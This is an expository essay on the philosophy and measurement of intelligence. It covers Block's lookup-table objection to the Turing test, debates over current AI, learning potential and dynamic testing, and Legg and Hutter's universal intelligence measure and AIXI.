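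Block foresaw the objection about size and put the number of sensible hour-long conversations at around 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He suggested that a smaller table might do if the programmers limited the vocabulary and added tricks like Weizenbaum's, since real people also misread things, lose interest and ramble. McDermott replies that nobody has ever produced a short list of tricks that would shrink the table enough. Anyone who managed it would need ways to keep track of facts, grammar and the topic of conversation, which would amount to serious AI research. The result might pass the test, but it would no longer be obviously unintelligent.

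Block's main answer is that the machine only needs to be logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. If someone defines a square as a shape with four equal sides, a rhombus refutes the definition even if nobody has ever drawn one. Similarly, if intelligence *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, even in a universe with different physics and more room.

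This is a good answer to someone who offers a definition, but it is much weaker against Turing, who did not offer one. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing's claim that a machine which does well in the game thinks needed to be true only in the actual world. A physically impossible machine is not a counterexample to that claim.

### Would it have the capacity?

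A lookup table built for an hour of conversation has no replies stored for anything after that hour, so one might deny that it has a general capacity for conversation. Block replies that people can't go on for ever either, and that no human being could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

The two cases do seem to differ. A person's ability to converse has no built-in limit, even though boredom or death eventually stops them, whereas the machine can continue only until its table runs out. Block accepts that, with unlimited memory and no distractions, people could probably go on indefinitely and his machine could not. But describing this difference means distinguishing how a person processes language from their memory and motivation, so anyone who uses it to exclude the machine has conceded that intelligence depends partly on internal processes. Within the hour, the machine's success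 rate is perfect by any of the accounts of ability in the previous section, so this premise seems secure as long as the test has a limit.

### Would it lack intelligence?

Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". It can make only the clever puns that its programmers thought of and included. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so in effect they play each other. His moves are all brilliant, but anyone who took him for a genius would change their mind on learning his method.

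The chess story supports Block less than it first appears to. If Jones had to play one grandmaster alone, he would lose, so ordinary observation of his behaviour could expose him. No such change of circumstances within the hour would expose the table. The table's origin doesn't settle the matter either, since Block says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo. The case against the table is that its processing is so elementary. Block thinks that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing but admits that he can't say what this consists of. He can leave that open, just as one could know that a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive was wrong without having a better definition.

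McDermott thinks it is too hasty to dismiss Block's table as unintelligent. He imagines that cognitive scientists one day write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind accurately enough to share her beliefs and powers of reasoning. Programmers routinely speed up software by computing some results in advance. If the test lasts only an hour, a computer with unlimited time could in principle do this for every remark the judge might make, then for every possible next remark, until only a list of conversations with their replies remained. That list would be equivalent to Block's table, and McDermott sees no plausible point in the process at which the program would stop being intelligent.

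But the absence of a sharp boundary does not show that the two ends are alike. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time still goes bald. McDermott's own rules also raise a difficulty. He disqualifies any table that actors wrote by playing out every conversation, because it would merely transmit the actors' thoughts after a delay. Yet to work out Bertha's replies in advance, the computer has to run the model of Bertha on each possible remark. If the model thinks, it thinks then, and the finished table is a recording of that thinking, much as it would be with the actors. McDermott does show that a table could have a very intelligent origin, but it would still be reasonable to attribute the intelligence to the program that the computer ran while making it.

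Legg and Hutter give Block a simpler reply. Their formal definition measures intelligence by how well an agent does across a very wide range of environments, regardless of how the agent works. They say they are content to call an agent intelligent if it really can solve a huge variety of problems, whether it does so through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

People's intuitions differ on this question, and two comparisons from Shieber help explain why. A child can fake a cold, because a cold is the hidden cause of the coughs, not the coughs themselves. But someone who talks for an hour in perfect Italian can't be faking fluency. Block treats intelligence more like the cold, while Legg and Hutter treat it more like fluency.

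Legg and Hutter's position is consistent, and it suits an engineer who needs a machine that works, since a table that really did succeed everywhere would be as useful as any other machine that did. It is harder to accept as an account of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, because most people who learn how the table works stop calling it intelligent. Legg and Hutter can reply that they are proposing a better concept for the study of machines, not reporting the ordinary one. In that case, they and Block are to some extent defining different things, and no experiment could decide between them.

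### What intelligence is, and what is evidence of it

Whether sensible behaviour is intelligence and whether it is good evidence of intelligence are separate questions. A footprint is excellent evidence that somebody walked across the sand, though it is not a person and the wind could in principle have made it. The logical possibility of Block's table bears on what intelligence is. But a judge who has just had a long conversation with an unknown machine should worry about that possibility only to the extent that the machine is likely to be such a table.

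Shieber answers that the judge can rule out Block's machine, given what we know about the universe. He accepts that the machine is logically possible and that passing the test therefore doesn't deductively prove intelligence. His case for the test as evidence begins with statistics. Suppose the judge can pick conversations at random from all the possible ones, and credits a machine with a general capacity if it can reply sensibly in at least half of them. If the machine's true rate were below half, the chance that it would reply sensibly in more than 75 of 100 conversations would be at most about 1 in 500. For more than 750 of 1,000, the chance would be around 1 in 10²⁷.

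He then applies the limits on storage. A machine that had memorised only the conversations it actually met would need little memory, but nobody can tell beforehand which conversations those will be. To handle even half of all possible conversations by memory alone, it would need a table larger than the universe can hold. A machine that passes enough tests of more than a minute or so must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Behaviour together with some physics thus supports a conclusion about what goes on inside the machine, which Block had thought a purely behavioural test could not establish.

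Real judges ask about the weather, childhood memories and famous puzzles rather than drawing questions at random from everything anyone could type, so a machine well prepared on popular topics could do better than its general capacity would justify. Shieber also claims to have refuted only Block's counterexample, and leaves open whether some other argument against the test succeeds. Block sketched another possible counterexample, a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movement of every particle in your body. It would not need a table, and Block thought it was arguably unintelligent too. But he gave only part of an argument for this, and Shieber reports that he later said it went too far.

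### The dispute over current AI

For most of the debate's history, no machine came near to holding a convincing conversation. In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist who think that this has changed (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

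Chen and colleagues begin with Turing's imitation game. In a version run in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5, a language model made by OpenAI, for the human 73 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues point out that this was more often than the judges took the actual humans for human. They add that language models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped leading mathematicians to prove theorems and generated scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

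The commentary's case doesn't rest on any single test. In a University of California news article, Johnson describes three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second includes olympiad medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. The commentary held that the leading models of early 2026 already met the first two. We credit other people with general intelligence on this kind of evidence, without requiring a Nobel Prize or looking inside their heads, and the commentary argues for applying the same standard to machines.

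Someone who sides with Block can object that we know a lot about other people before we test them. A person who passes a hard exam has a brain much like the examiner's and has read a tiny fraction of the text a language model is trained on. Legg and Hutter noticed the same problem with giving IQ tests to machines. A tester can assume that a human examinee is not a bundle of separate programs, each written for one type of question, but can't assume this of a computer. The same answers may therefore be weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from a machine. Facts about how the machine processes information help to predict whether it will succeed at tasks nobody has tried. Even someone who thinks, with Legg and Hutter, that only success matters in the end therefore has a reason to want them.

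Shieber's reasoning at least rules out the lookup table. Suppose a model's weights take up ten trillion bits. At five bits a word, a table of that size could not hold every plausible nine-word continuation of a conversation. A model that keeps making sense for pages must be using a more general method. It could still combine general methods with a lot of memorised text, including answers to questions that later appear in tests, and we can't tell from the size of its memory alone how much it relies on each.

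Chen and colleagues call some sceptics dogmatic for retreating before each new success and always predicting failure just beyond it. The complaint is fair against a critic who asks for facts about inner processing without saying which facts would count. A sceptic with a better case would name a particular shortcut, such as matching a question to a similar one in the training text, and say on which new questions a model that used it would fail. Saying that the model only predicts the next word is not enough, because that describes what the model produces and not how it works out the prediction. Showing that it works differently from a brain is not enough either, because the Martians also work differently from a brain.

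## What a learner can do now and what it could learn

Block's lookup machine never learns anything. If a judge taught it a new card game, it would play sensibly only because its programmers had written out that lesson in advance. Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity" in the same 1921 symposium as Colvin, and anyone who accepts his definition has a simple reason to call the machine unintelligent. Oddly, the definition may also make a healthy six-year-old more intelligent than an adult, because the child can acquire most of what the adult knows and has far longer to do it.

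IQ scores obscure the difference between what a person can do now and what they could learn, because the scores adjust for age. Legg and Hutter explain that the original quotient of 1912 was a child's mental age, meaning the age at which a typical child does as well, divided by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Testers now compare people with others of their own age, so the average six-year-old and the average forty-year-old both score 100, although the forty-year-old would answer far more questions correctly on the same test.

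### How much time the learner gets

Whether the child or the adult does better depends on how much time they have to learn. With no time, the adult wins easily. With an afternoon, the adult usually still wins, because someone who has played dozens of board games learns a new one faster than a child who has played three. With unlimited time, the child may become as good as the adult or better.

Language learning is a real case in which the order changes, since very young children seem to be among the worst learners over one year but among the best over ten. In 1978 Catherine Snow and Marian Hoefnagel-Höhle reported on English speakers of different ages who were learning Dutch in the Netherlands. Teenagers and adults made the fastest progress in the first few months. By the end of a year, children aged eight to ten and young teenagers had the best command of Dutch, while those aged three to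 five scored lowest on every test. Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport later tested Korean and Chinese speakers who had lived in the United States for years. Those who had arrived between the ages of three and seven knew English grammar as well as native speakers did, and those who had arrived as adults generally did much worse. The two studies used different languages and tests, so the comparison is rough.

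Woodrow's definition doesn't specify a period for learning. If the period is unlimited, a six-year-old has time to grow up, so comparing the child with an adult becomes a comparison of two adults. A fertilised egg can also become a mathematician, given time and the right conditions, but nobody calls it intelligent. Learning potential is a useful notion only if it describes the learner as they are now, which is a reason to judge it by how fast they learn over a stated period.

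### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed dividing general intelligence into *fluid* intelligence, the ability to work out relations among unfamiliar things, and *crystallised* intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has already built up, such as vocabulary and arithmetic. A typical fluid test is Raven's progressive matrices, in which the examinee sees a sequence of simple shapes and picks the one that continues the pattern. Fluid scores tend to peak in early adulthood and then decline, while vocabulary often keeps growing well into middle age.

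Cattell thought that people develop crystallised intelligence by using their fluid intelligence to learn. Crystallised knowledge also helps people learn quickly, so crystallised tests measure part of a person's potential as well as what they have already learned, and fluid tests don't measure all of that potential. For example, a person who already speaks Spanish will learn Portuguese much faster than an equally clever person who speaks only Finnish.

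A fluid score also reflects present ability rather than pure potential. It records how many unfamiliar problems someone can solve today, without further learning, and that ability depends partly on past experience. James Flynn found that young Dutch men tested for military service in 1982 scored about 20 IQ points higher on Raven's matrices than those tested in 1952. Genes can't have changed enough in thirty years to explain this, so something in the men's upbringing, schooling or familiarity with such puzzles must have raised their scores. Test designers also can't ensure that a problem measures fluid ability in everybody. Someone who works out a pattern the first time may remember the trick the next time, and the answer sheet will look the same.

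### Testing with help

Legg and Hutter call the usual one-off tests, including Raven's, *static tests*. In a *dynamic test*, the examiner teaches the test-taker and observes what difference the teaching makes.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the classic argument for this in the 1930s. Two children each have a mental age of eight, meaning that on their own they can solve the problems a typical eight-year-old can. The examiner then gives them harder problems with a little help, such as a leading question or the first step of a solution. One child now solves problems meant for twelve-year-olds, and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help the *zone of proximal development*. It is four years for the first child and one for the second, and he expected the first to do better at school.

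The example shows that two children with equal scores can differ, but it doesn't show how. The first child may learn faster, or she may have been able to solve the harder problems all along but misunderstood the instructions until the examiner's question clarified them. In that case, the help only let her show what she could already do. A dynamic tester can reduce this doubt by making sure at the start that both children understand the task, and by checking a week later whether the improvement carries over to new problems without help. Evaluators face a similar doubt when added training raises an AI system's score.

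Later psychologists turned the idea into several procedures. Reuven Feuerstein worked in Israel with immigrant children who had scored very low on ordinary tests. In his procedure, the examiner taught freely and adapted to each child. Milton Budoff, in the United States, gave a test, coached the children on how to approach the problems and tested them again. Some children with low first scores improved a great deal and others hardly at all. Ann Brown and Joseph Campione wrote a fixed series of hints for each problem, from a vague nudge to nearly the whole answer, and counted how many each child needed. They then altered the problems slightly and counted again. These counts helped predict how much children would later improve, even after allowing for their IQ.

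It is less clear whether dynamic tests generally predict better than ordinary ones. In 2008 Erin Caffrey, Douglas Fuchs and Lynn Fuchs reviewed 24 studies and found that, overall, the two kinds of test correlated about equally well with later achievement. Dynamic tests did better for students with disabilities. They also did better when the examiner gave the same help whatever the child answered, which doesn't fit well with Feuerstein's belief that help should be tailored to the child.

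A dynamic test might measure learning potential well and still fail to predict school results. Most classrooms don't offer the patient, individual help that the examiner gave, so a child who would thrive on it may never get it. In that case, what the child already knows, which a static test measures, is a good predictor of how the next year will go. It would be fairer to judge a dynamic test by how children do once they get this kind of teaching, but such studies are much more expensive.

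Measuring a gain is also harder than measuring a level. Psychologists call the share of the variation in scores that does not come from random error the *reliability* of a test. If two tests have the same spread of scores, and their errors are unrelated, then

reliability of the gain = (average reliability of the two tests − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

If the tests before and after coaching each have a reliability of 0.9, which is high, and their scores correlate at 0.8, the reliability of the gain is only (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Half the variation in children's measured gains is then noise. A child who starts near the top of the scale also has little room to gain, however fast she learns.

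Practical difficulties have also kept the method marginal. A school or an army can give a written test to hundreds of people at once, while a dynamic test may take a trained examiner hours with one child, and a more encouraging examiner may get better results. For Legg and Hutter, one mark of a good test is that a person can't improve much by retaking it soon afterwards. A dynamic tester hopes for that improvement, so the usual check on a test's consistency doesn't apply in any simple way.

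### Does IQ measure a limit?

In *Does IQ measure cognitive capacity?*, a post for Genetics and Human Agency, Turkheimer questions the common view that a low IQ score shows what someone could ever become. In what he calls the weak version of intelligence, IQ only describes how well some people think now compared with others. The strong version uses IQ to explain those differences, on the assumption that people who do badly lack the potential to do better.

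He compares IQ with an imaginary "HQ", an average of blood pressure, cholesterol, lung function and other measures of health. HQ would predict mortality and medical bills, and it would run in families. It would be a useful summary of how someone's body is doing, but few people would take it for an inner quality that explains why some of us are healthier than others, or search the brain for health centres. So even though IQ predicts many things, that doesn't show that it measures a limit.

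Turkheimer takes the evidence against his view seriously. Children adopted at birth have IQs that correlate at about 0.3 with those of their biological parents, and decades of educational programmes and adoption studies suggest that IQ is hard to change. He replies to the first point that HQ would be heritable too. This seems right, since short-sightedness is also heritable and spectacles correct it. The second point is stronger, but it covers only the programmes and homes that researchers could study. Nobody can infer from those alone what a child would achieve under a kind of teaching that doesn't yet exist.

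He reaches no verdict, and admits that when someone with a serious brain injury gets a low score, he too takes it to show what that person *can* do. The question is hard partly because "potential" has several meanings, which he illustrates with a talented oboist called Lena. Calling her talented might mean that she would become exceptional if she worked long and hard, or that she learns the oboe more easily than others do. It might mean that in any imaginable environment she would end up better than people with the same exposure to the instrument. Or it might refer to something in her body, such as long fingers or perfect pitch. Someone can be talented in one of these senses but not another, since a person who learns quickly at first may stop improving early.

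The claim about any imaginable environment is the hardest to support. Biologists use a *reaction norm* to describe the trait expected from each combination of genes and surroundings. If one child does better than another in a strict school and worse in a relaxed one, neither simply has more potential. An IQ score may be good evidence of how someone will do in surroundings much like their present ones, but it is much weaker evidence of a limit on what they could become.

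### Potential abilities in machines

With machines, it is possible to say exactly what bare potential amounts to, and it turns out to be far too generous. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Some Turing machines can do only one thing, such as multiply two numbers, but a *universal* machine can imitate any of the others. Barmpalias and Dowe (2012), in *Universality Probability of a Prefix-Free Machine*, define this precisely for the class of machines they study. A machine U is universal if, for every machine M in the class, there is some string of symbols τ such that

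U(τσ) = M(σ) for every input σ.

The string τ works as a program that, once read, makes U treat whatever comes next exactly as M would. So if any machine can play chess, every universal machine could do so after reading some string. The same is true of any other ability a program can provide. An ordinary laptop is universal apart from its limited memory, and according to *Reprogramming Matter, Life, and Purpose* (2017), even "apparently silly devices" could be reprogrammed to behave like smart ones. If potential meant only that some input would produce the ability, all universal machines would have the same potential.

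The same problem applies to people. *Cognitive Development and Potential* (2017), a chapter of José Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds*, raises the question of whether humans, who are in a way universal machines too, could acquire any ability if speed did not matter. Someone with a printed chess program, a pencil and endless paper could work through its instructions by hand and eventually produce a brilliant move, but it would take many decades. If speed is ignored, nearly everyone is a potential grandmaster, so this notion of potential doesn't help a chess coach choose a pupil.

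*On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2013) starts from the ordinary idea of potential, which is a matter of speed and probability, and extends it to machines that turn an input into an output and to machines that interact with an environment. It defines permanent and temporal potentials separately for both kinds of machine, since a machine may acquire an ability for good or only for a while. Speed is also central to François Chollet's later measure of intelligence as efficiency in learning.

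Suppose two universal machines each get their input from coin tosses. A 20-bit program would make the first machine add, while the second needs a 60-bit program. The chance that the tosses begin with the right program is about one in a million for the first machine and one in a billion billion for the second. Both *could* become adding machines, but the first is about a trillion times as likely to do so from random tosses.

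Coin tosses are a terrible teacher, and a different environment might reverse the order. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe stress that potential depends on the *environment distribution*, meaning which environments the machine might find itself in and how probable each one is. One simple way to write this is

potential by time t = Σ p(e) × P(the machine has the ability by time t in environment e),

where p(e) is the probability of environment e and the sum runs over all the environments. Suppose two learning programs each get a hundred lessons in arithmetic, either from a tutor who puts the examples in order of difficulty or from an unsorted pile of examples. The assumed chances that they learn to add are:

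| | Tutor | Unsorted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 90% | 10% |
| Program B | 60% | 50% |

If the two environments are equally probable, A's potential is 50 per cent and B's is 55. If the tutor is available four times in five, A's rises to 74 per cent and B's only to 58. Both rankings are correct, so a claim that one program has more potential is incomplete without the environments, their probabilities and a time limit. The time limit matters because after a million lessons all four figures might be close to 100 per cent, and the two programs would again look the same.

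Averaged over the two programs, the columns of the table show a 75 per cent chance of success with the tutor and 30 per cent with the unsorted examples. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe likewise analyse the potential of environments as well as that of the machines in them. Good teaching is an environment with high potential for many learners. But part of the effect depends on the match between learner and environment. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so an experimenter who used only lights might badly underrate the rats.

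### Staying able to learn

Learning can also use up potential. A universal machine that reads a program for addition may turn into an adding machine that no later input can change, losing its potential to do anything else. Chris Wallace, a physicist and statistician at Monash University, suspected that every individual eventually loses its universality in a similar way as it accumulates information. He proposed a measure of this risk, called *universality probability*, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe take up in their study of potential. It is the probability that a machine fed random bits forever stays universal, meaning that after every bit, some further input could still make it imitate any other machine.

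Barmpalias and Dowe proved that for a universal machine this probability is always strictly between 0 and 1. Wallace had believed it was zero for every machine. The probability can't be 1 because some program turns the machine into one that never again produces any output. If that program is ten bits long, random input begins with it once in 1,024 times, so the machine loses its universality at least that often.

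An example shows why the probability isn't zero. Suppose a machine ignores its input until it receives a start signal, and then accepts any program. The signal is two zeros in the first two bits or, failing that, three zeros in the next three bits, four in the next four, and so on. The chance that random bits never supply the signal is 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 and so on, or about 0.58. Even then, a programmer could still send the signal at any stage, so the machine stays universal. Every other universal machine can imitate this one after reading some program of fixed length, and random bits have a small but positive probability of supplying that program. So every universal machine has some chance of staying universal forever.

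A high universality probability shows only that random experience is unlikely to destroy a machine's potential. It is not a sign of intelligence, since the waiting machine keeps all its potential by never learning anything. Judging learning potential also requires knowing how likely useful abilities are to appear, and how soon.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also discuss whether machines should be designed to be intelligent or potentially intelligent. Turing suggested in 1950 that programmers might build a machine like a child's mind and educate it, instead of imitating an adult mind. A buyer who needs the accounts done tomorrow should prefer the machine that can already do them. Someone who doesn't know what work there will be in ten years has a reason to prefer the child machine, even if it scores worse on every test today.

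## Legg and Hutter's formal definition of intelligence

Any claim about learning potential depends on which environments the learner might meet, how probable each is and how much time the learner has. In 2007 Legg and Hutter tried to specify all three in a definition of intelligence for people, animals and machines. They began with the sentence "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it piece by piece into a formula.

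They based the sentence on what experts' definitions have in common. Nearly all of these describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Most mention some kind of success, which implies a goal, and many mention learning or adapting, which implies that the individual doesn't fully know its surroundings in advance. In an earlier version, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), Legg and Hutter used "general ability" in the same sentence and described what they wanted from machines as "a very general capacity to adapt and perform well". They used ability, capacity and performance almost interchangeably, so it isn't obvious which one the formula measures.

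### Agents, environments and rewards

An *agent* is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. An *environment* is whatever responds to the agent's actions. The environment sends the agent an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well things are going. The agent then takes an action, the environment sends another observation and reward, and so on.

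Legg and Hutter use rewards to set goals because a tester can't assume that a machine will understand an explanation, just as a trainer can't explain a trick to a dog. The trainer instead gives the dog a treat when it does the trick, and the dog has to find out what earns the treat. In a narrow sense the dog's goal is always to get more treats, but the trainer can use treats to set almost any task. When the dog fails, however, the trainer can't easily tell whether the trick was too hard or the dog never worked out what the trick was.

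One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess wins both coins, so the reward is either a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, while zero heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best player always guesses one. If the coins were heavily biased, a good player would notice after a while and change the guess.

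The *history* is the full record of observations, rewards and actions so far. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that specifies the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, for every possible history. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and so is "guess one for twenty rounds, then guess whatever has come up most often". The environment, written μ, is a rule that specifies the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history.

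The formal definition identifies an agent with its policy. How the agent arrives at its actions makes no difference, which is why Legg and Hutter were not worried by Block's lookup table. But a policy also specifies actions for histories the agent never experiences, so it includes what the agent would do as well as what it does.

### Adding up the rewards

Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round. A second agent explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. After 640 rounds their totals are equal, and after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much a late reward is worth compared with an early one.

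The usual solution is to *discount* later rewards, for example by multiplying each one by 0.95 for every round of delay. A reward 100 rounds away then keeps less than 1 per cent of its value. Legg and Hutter rejected this because any fixed discount limits how far ahead an agent needs to look, and there is always some task that requires looking further. Instead, they admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, however long the interaction lasts. The value of a policy in an environment is then

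V(π, μ) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, which is at most 1,

where r₁ is the reward in the first round, and so on. The *expected* value is an average over everything that chance might bring, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

This puts the time limit into the environments. For example, a game might give a reward of 1/2 for the right move in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. A player who knows the right move from the start gets a total reward of 1, while a player who gets it wrong three times before finding it gets only 1/8. If the same game began with a thousand practice rounds that gave no reward but showed whether each move was right, both players would get 1. The definition includes both games, and every other schedule of rewards that a program could produce within the limit.

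### Which environments, and how much each one counts

In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. They regard such flexibility as a defining feature of intelligence, so they wanted the range of environments to be as wide as possible. They chose all the *computable* ones, meaning those that a computer program could specify. A computable environment can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can specify that heads and tails each have a probability of one half, even though no program can predict a series of coin tosses.

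There are infinitely many computable environments, so giving each the same weight, however small, would make the weights add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everybody answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. The examiner marks 10 as correct only because its rule is simpler. Legg and Hutter want an agent that prefers simple explanations to do well on average, and it will if simple environments carry more weight.

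Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. For a typical random string of the same length, no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. The program runs on a particular universal machine, called the *reference machine*, and the choice of machine can affect the results.

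An environment whose shortest program is K bits long has weight 2^(−K), which is the probability that K fair coin tosses would produce that program. Each extra bit halves the weight. No complete program for the reference machine is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1.

A complex environment need not be difficult. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment has intricate relationships between actions and observations but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Conversely, the board game Go has short rules but is extremely hard to play well. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor concerns which explanation of one's surroundings to believe, and a simple explanation can be hard to act on.

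Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that the result is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score. Some concentration of this kind is unavoidable, because when infinitely many weights have a finite sum, some finite group of environments must account for nearly all of the total. Legg and Hutter could choose which group, and Occam's razor is at least a principled reason for their choice.

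### The formula and a small example

The *universal intelligence* of an agent, written Υ(π), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose rewards never total more than 1. V stands for the ability to achieve goals, and the sum supplies the wide range of environments.

An example with only three environments shows how the weights work. The values in the last two columns are assumed:

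| Environment | Complexity (bits) | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 6 | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 0.1 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/64, or about 0.053. The generalist scores 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/64, or about 0.277. Their unweighted averages are 0.4 and 0.5, so the weights increase the ratio between their scores from 1.25 to about five. Becoming perfect at C would raise the generalist's score by only 0.014, about the same as improving from 0.8 to just under 0.86 in A.

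Legg and Hutter treat Deep Blue as a specialist of this kind. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but that environment has a tiny weight because chess takes far more than six bits to specify. Deep Blue can't do anything else. They compare it with a very simple learning program that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions. Nine times out of ten the program takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but they rank it above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments.

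They then improve this program in steps. A version with a longer memory can learn to alternate between "up" and "down" in a game that rewards only changes of direction. A version that also plans two moves ahead does well in a game with a playground slide, where climbing brings no reward but sliding down brings much more than resting at the bottom. Each version scores higher than the one before, as one would expect of a measure of intelligence. Ranking Deep Blue below all of them is reasonable if intelligence means generality, but the ranking does not reflect how well each program plays chess.

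### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The measure grew out of Hutter's earlier work on an agent called AIXI. AIXI initially treats every computable environment as possible and simpler ones as more probable. After each observation and reward, it uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to give more weight to the environments that best fit what happened. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all possible futures.

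AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI tries unfamiliar actions when what it might learn is likely to bring more reward later, and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

An agent's score is its expected reward averaged across all the environments, with each weighted by 2^(−K). In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) treat the weighted mixture as a single environment, and the agent's intelligence is its value in that environment. AIXI chooses its actions to maximise this value, so no agent can score higher.

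AIXI's perfect score doesn't guarantee that it will be the best agent in any particular environment. In its first game of chess, it would have to discover the rules, and Deep Blue would probably beat it. Legg and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI approaches the best possible performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. Researchers also conjectured that it would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), this is false for some choices of the initial weights.

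Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Genewein and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that includes Legg and Hutter, use AIXI as the theoretical end point of a scale on which human-level AI is an early stage. They say they don't use the score literally and value it mainly as a way to think about what happens as the range of relevant tasks widens.

### Why the score depends on expected success

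An intelligent choice can turn out badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" If you answer "Yes", he gives you the note. If you answer "No", he keeps it. He then does the same with the next note. After trying both answers a few times, any sensible person would say "Yes" every time. But the questioner has decided to shoot anyone who says "Yes" in round 13. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" in that round and survive.

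The dim player made the worse choice but got the better result, so if we judged intelligence by what happened that day, the dim player would rank higher. Averaging over chance inside the game wouldn't change that ranking, because the questioner's plan involves no chance. The sensible player's value in this environment is low, and the sensible player scores higher overall only because the definition also averages over other environments.

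Suppose leaving the game alive is worth 0.8 and each note is worth 0.01. In the ordinary game, where nobody has a gun, the sensible player takes every note and earns 1.00. The dim player says "No" in every odd-numbered round, takes ten notes and earns 0.90. In the fatal game, the dim player again earns 0.90, while the sensible player takes twelve notes before being shot and earns 0.12.

The program for the fatal game needs an extra instruction about round 13. If this takes ten more bits, the fatal game has 1/1,024 of the ordinary game's weight. The sensible player gains 0.10 in the ordinary game and loses 0.78 in the fatal one, but weighting reduces that loss to less than 0.001. A game in which the questioner shoots anyone who says "No" in round 13 should be about as complex as the other fatal game, so without some warning, a player has no more reason to fear one answer than the other.

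### Does the formula measure capacity or performance?

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls universal intelligence "a scalar measure of performance in decision making", and Legg and Hutter describe their perspective as performance-orientated. But if performance is what a system does on a particular occasion, the formula doesn't measure it, because the formula covers all computable environments and an agent only ever meets a tiny fraction of them. Deep Blue's score, for example, includes how it would do in mazes and card games it was never given.

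Like Jaster's modal success rate, universal intelligence counts successes across possible situations and not just actual attempts. But Jaster counts only the situations in which the person intends to succeed, while Legg and Hutter count all of them. Their formula measures what an agent would achieve, which may be less than what it could achieve if it tried. Block preferred a capacity to a disposition for the same reason.

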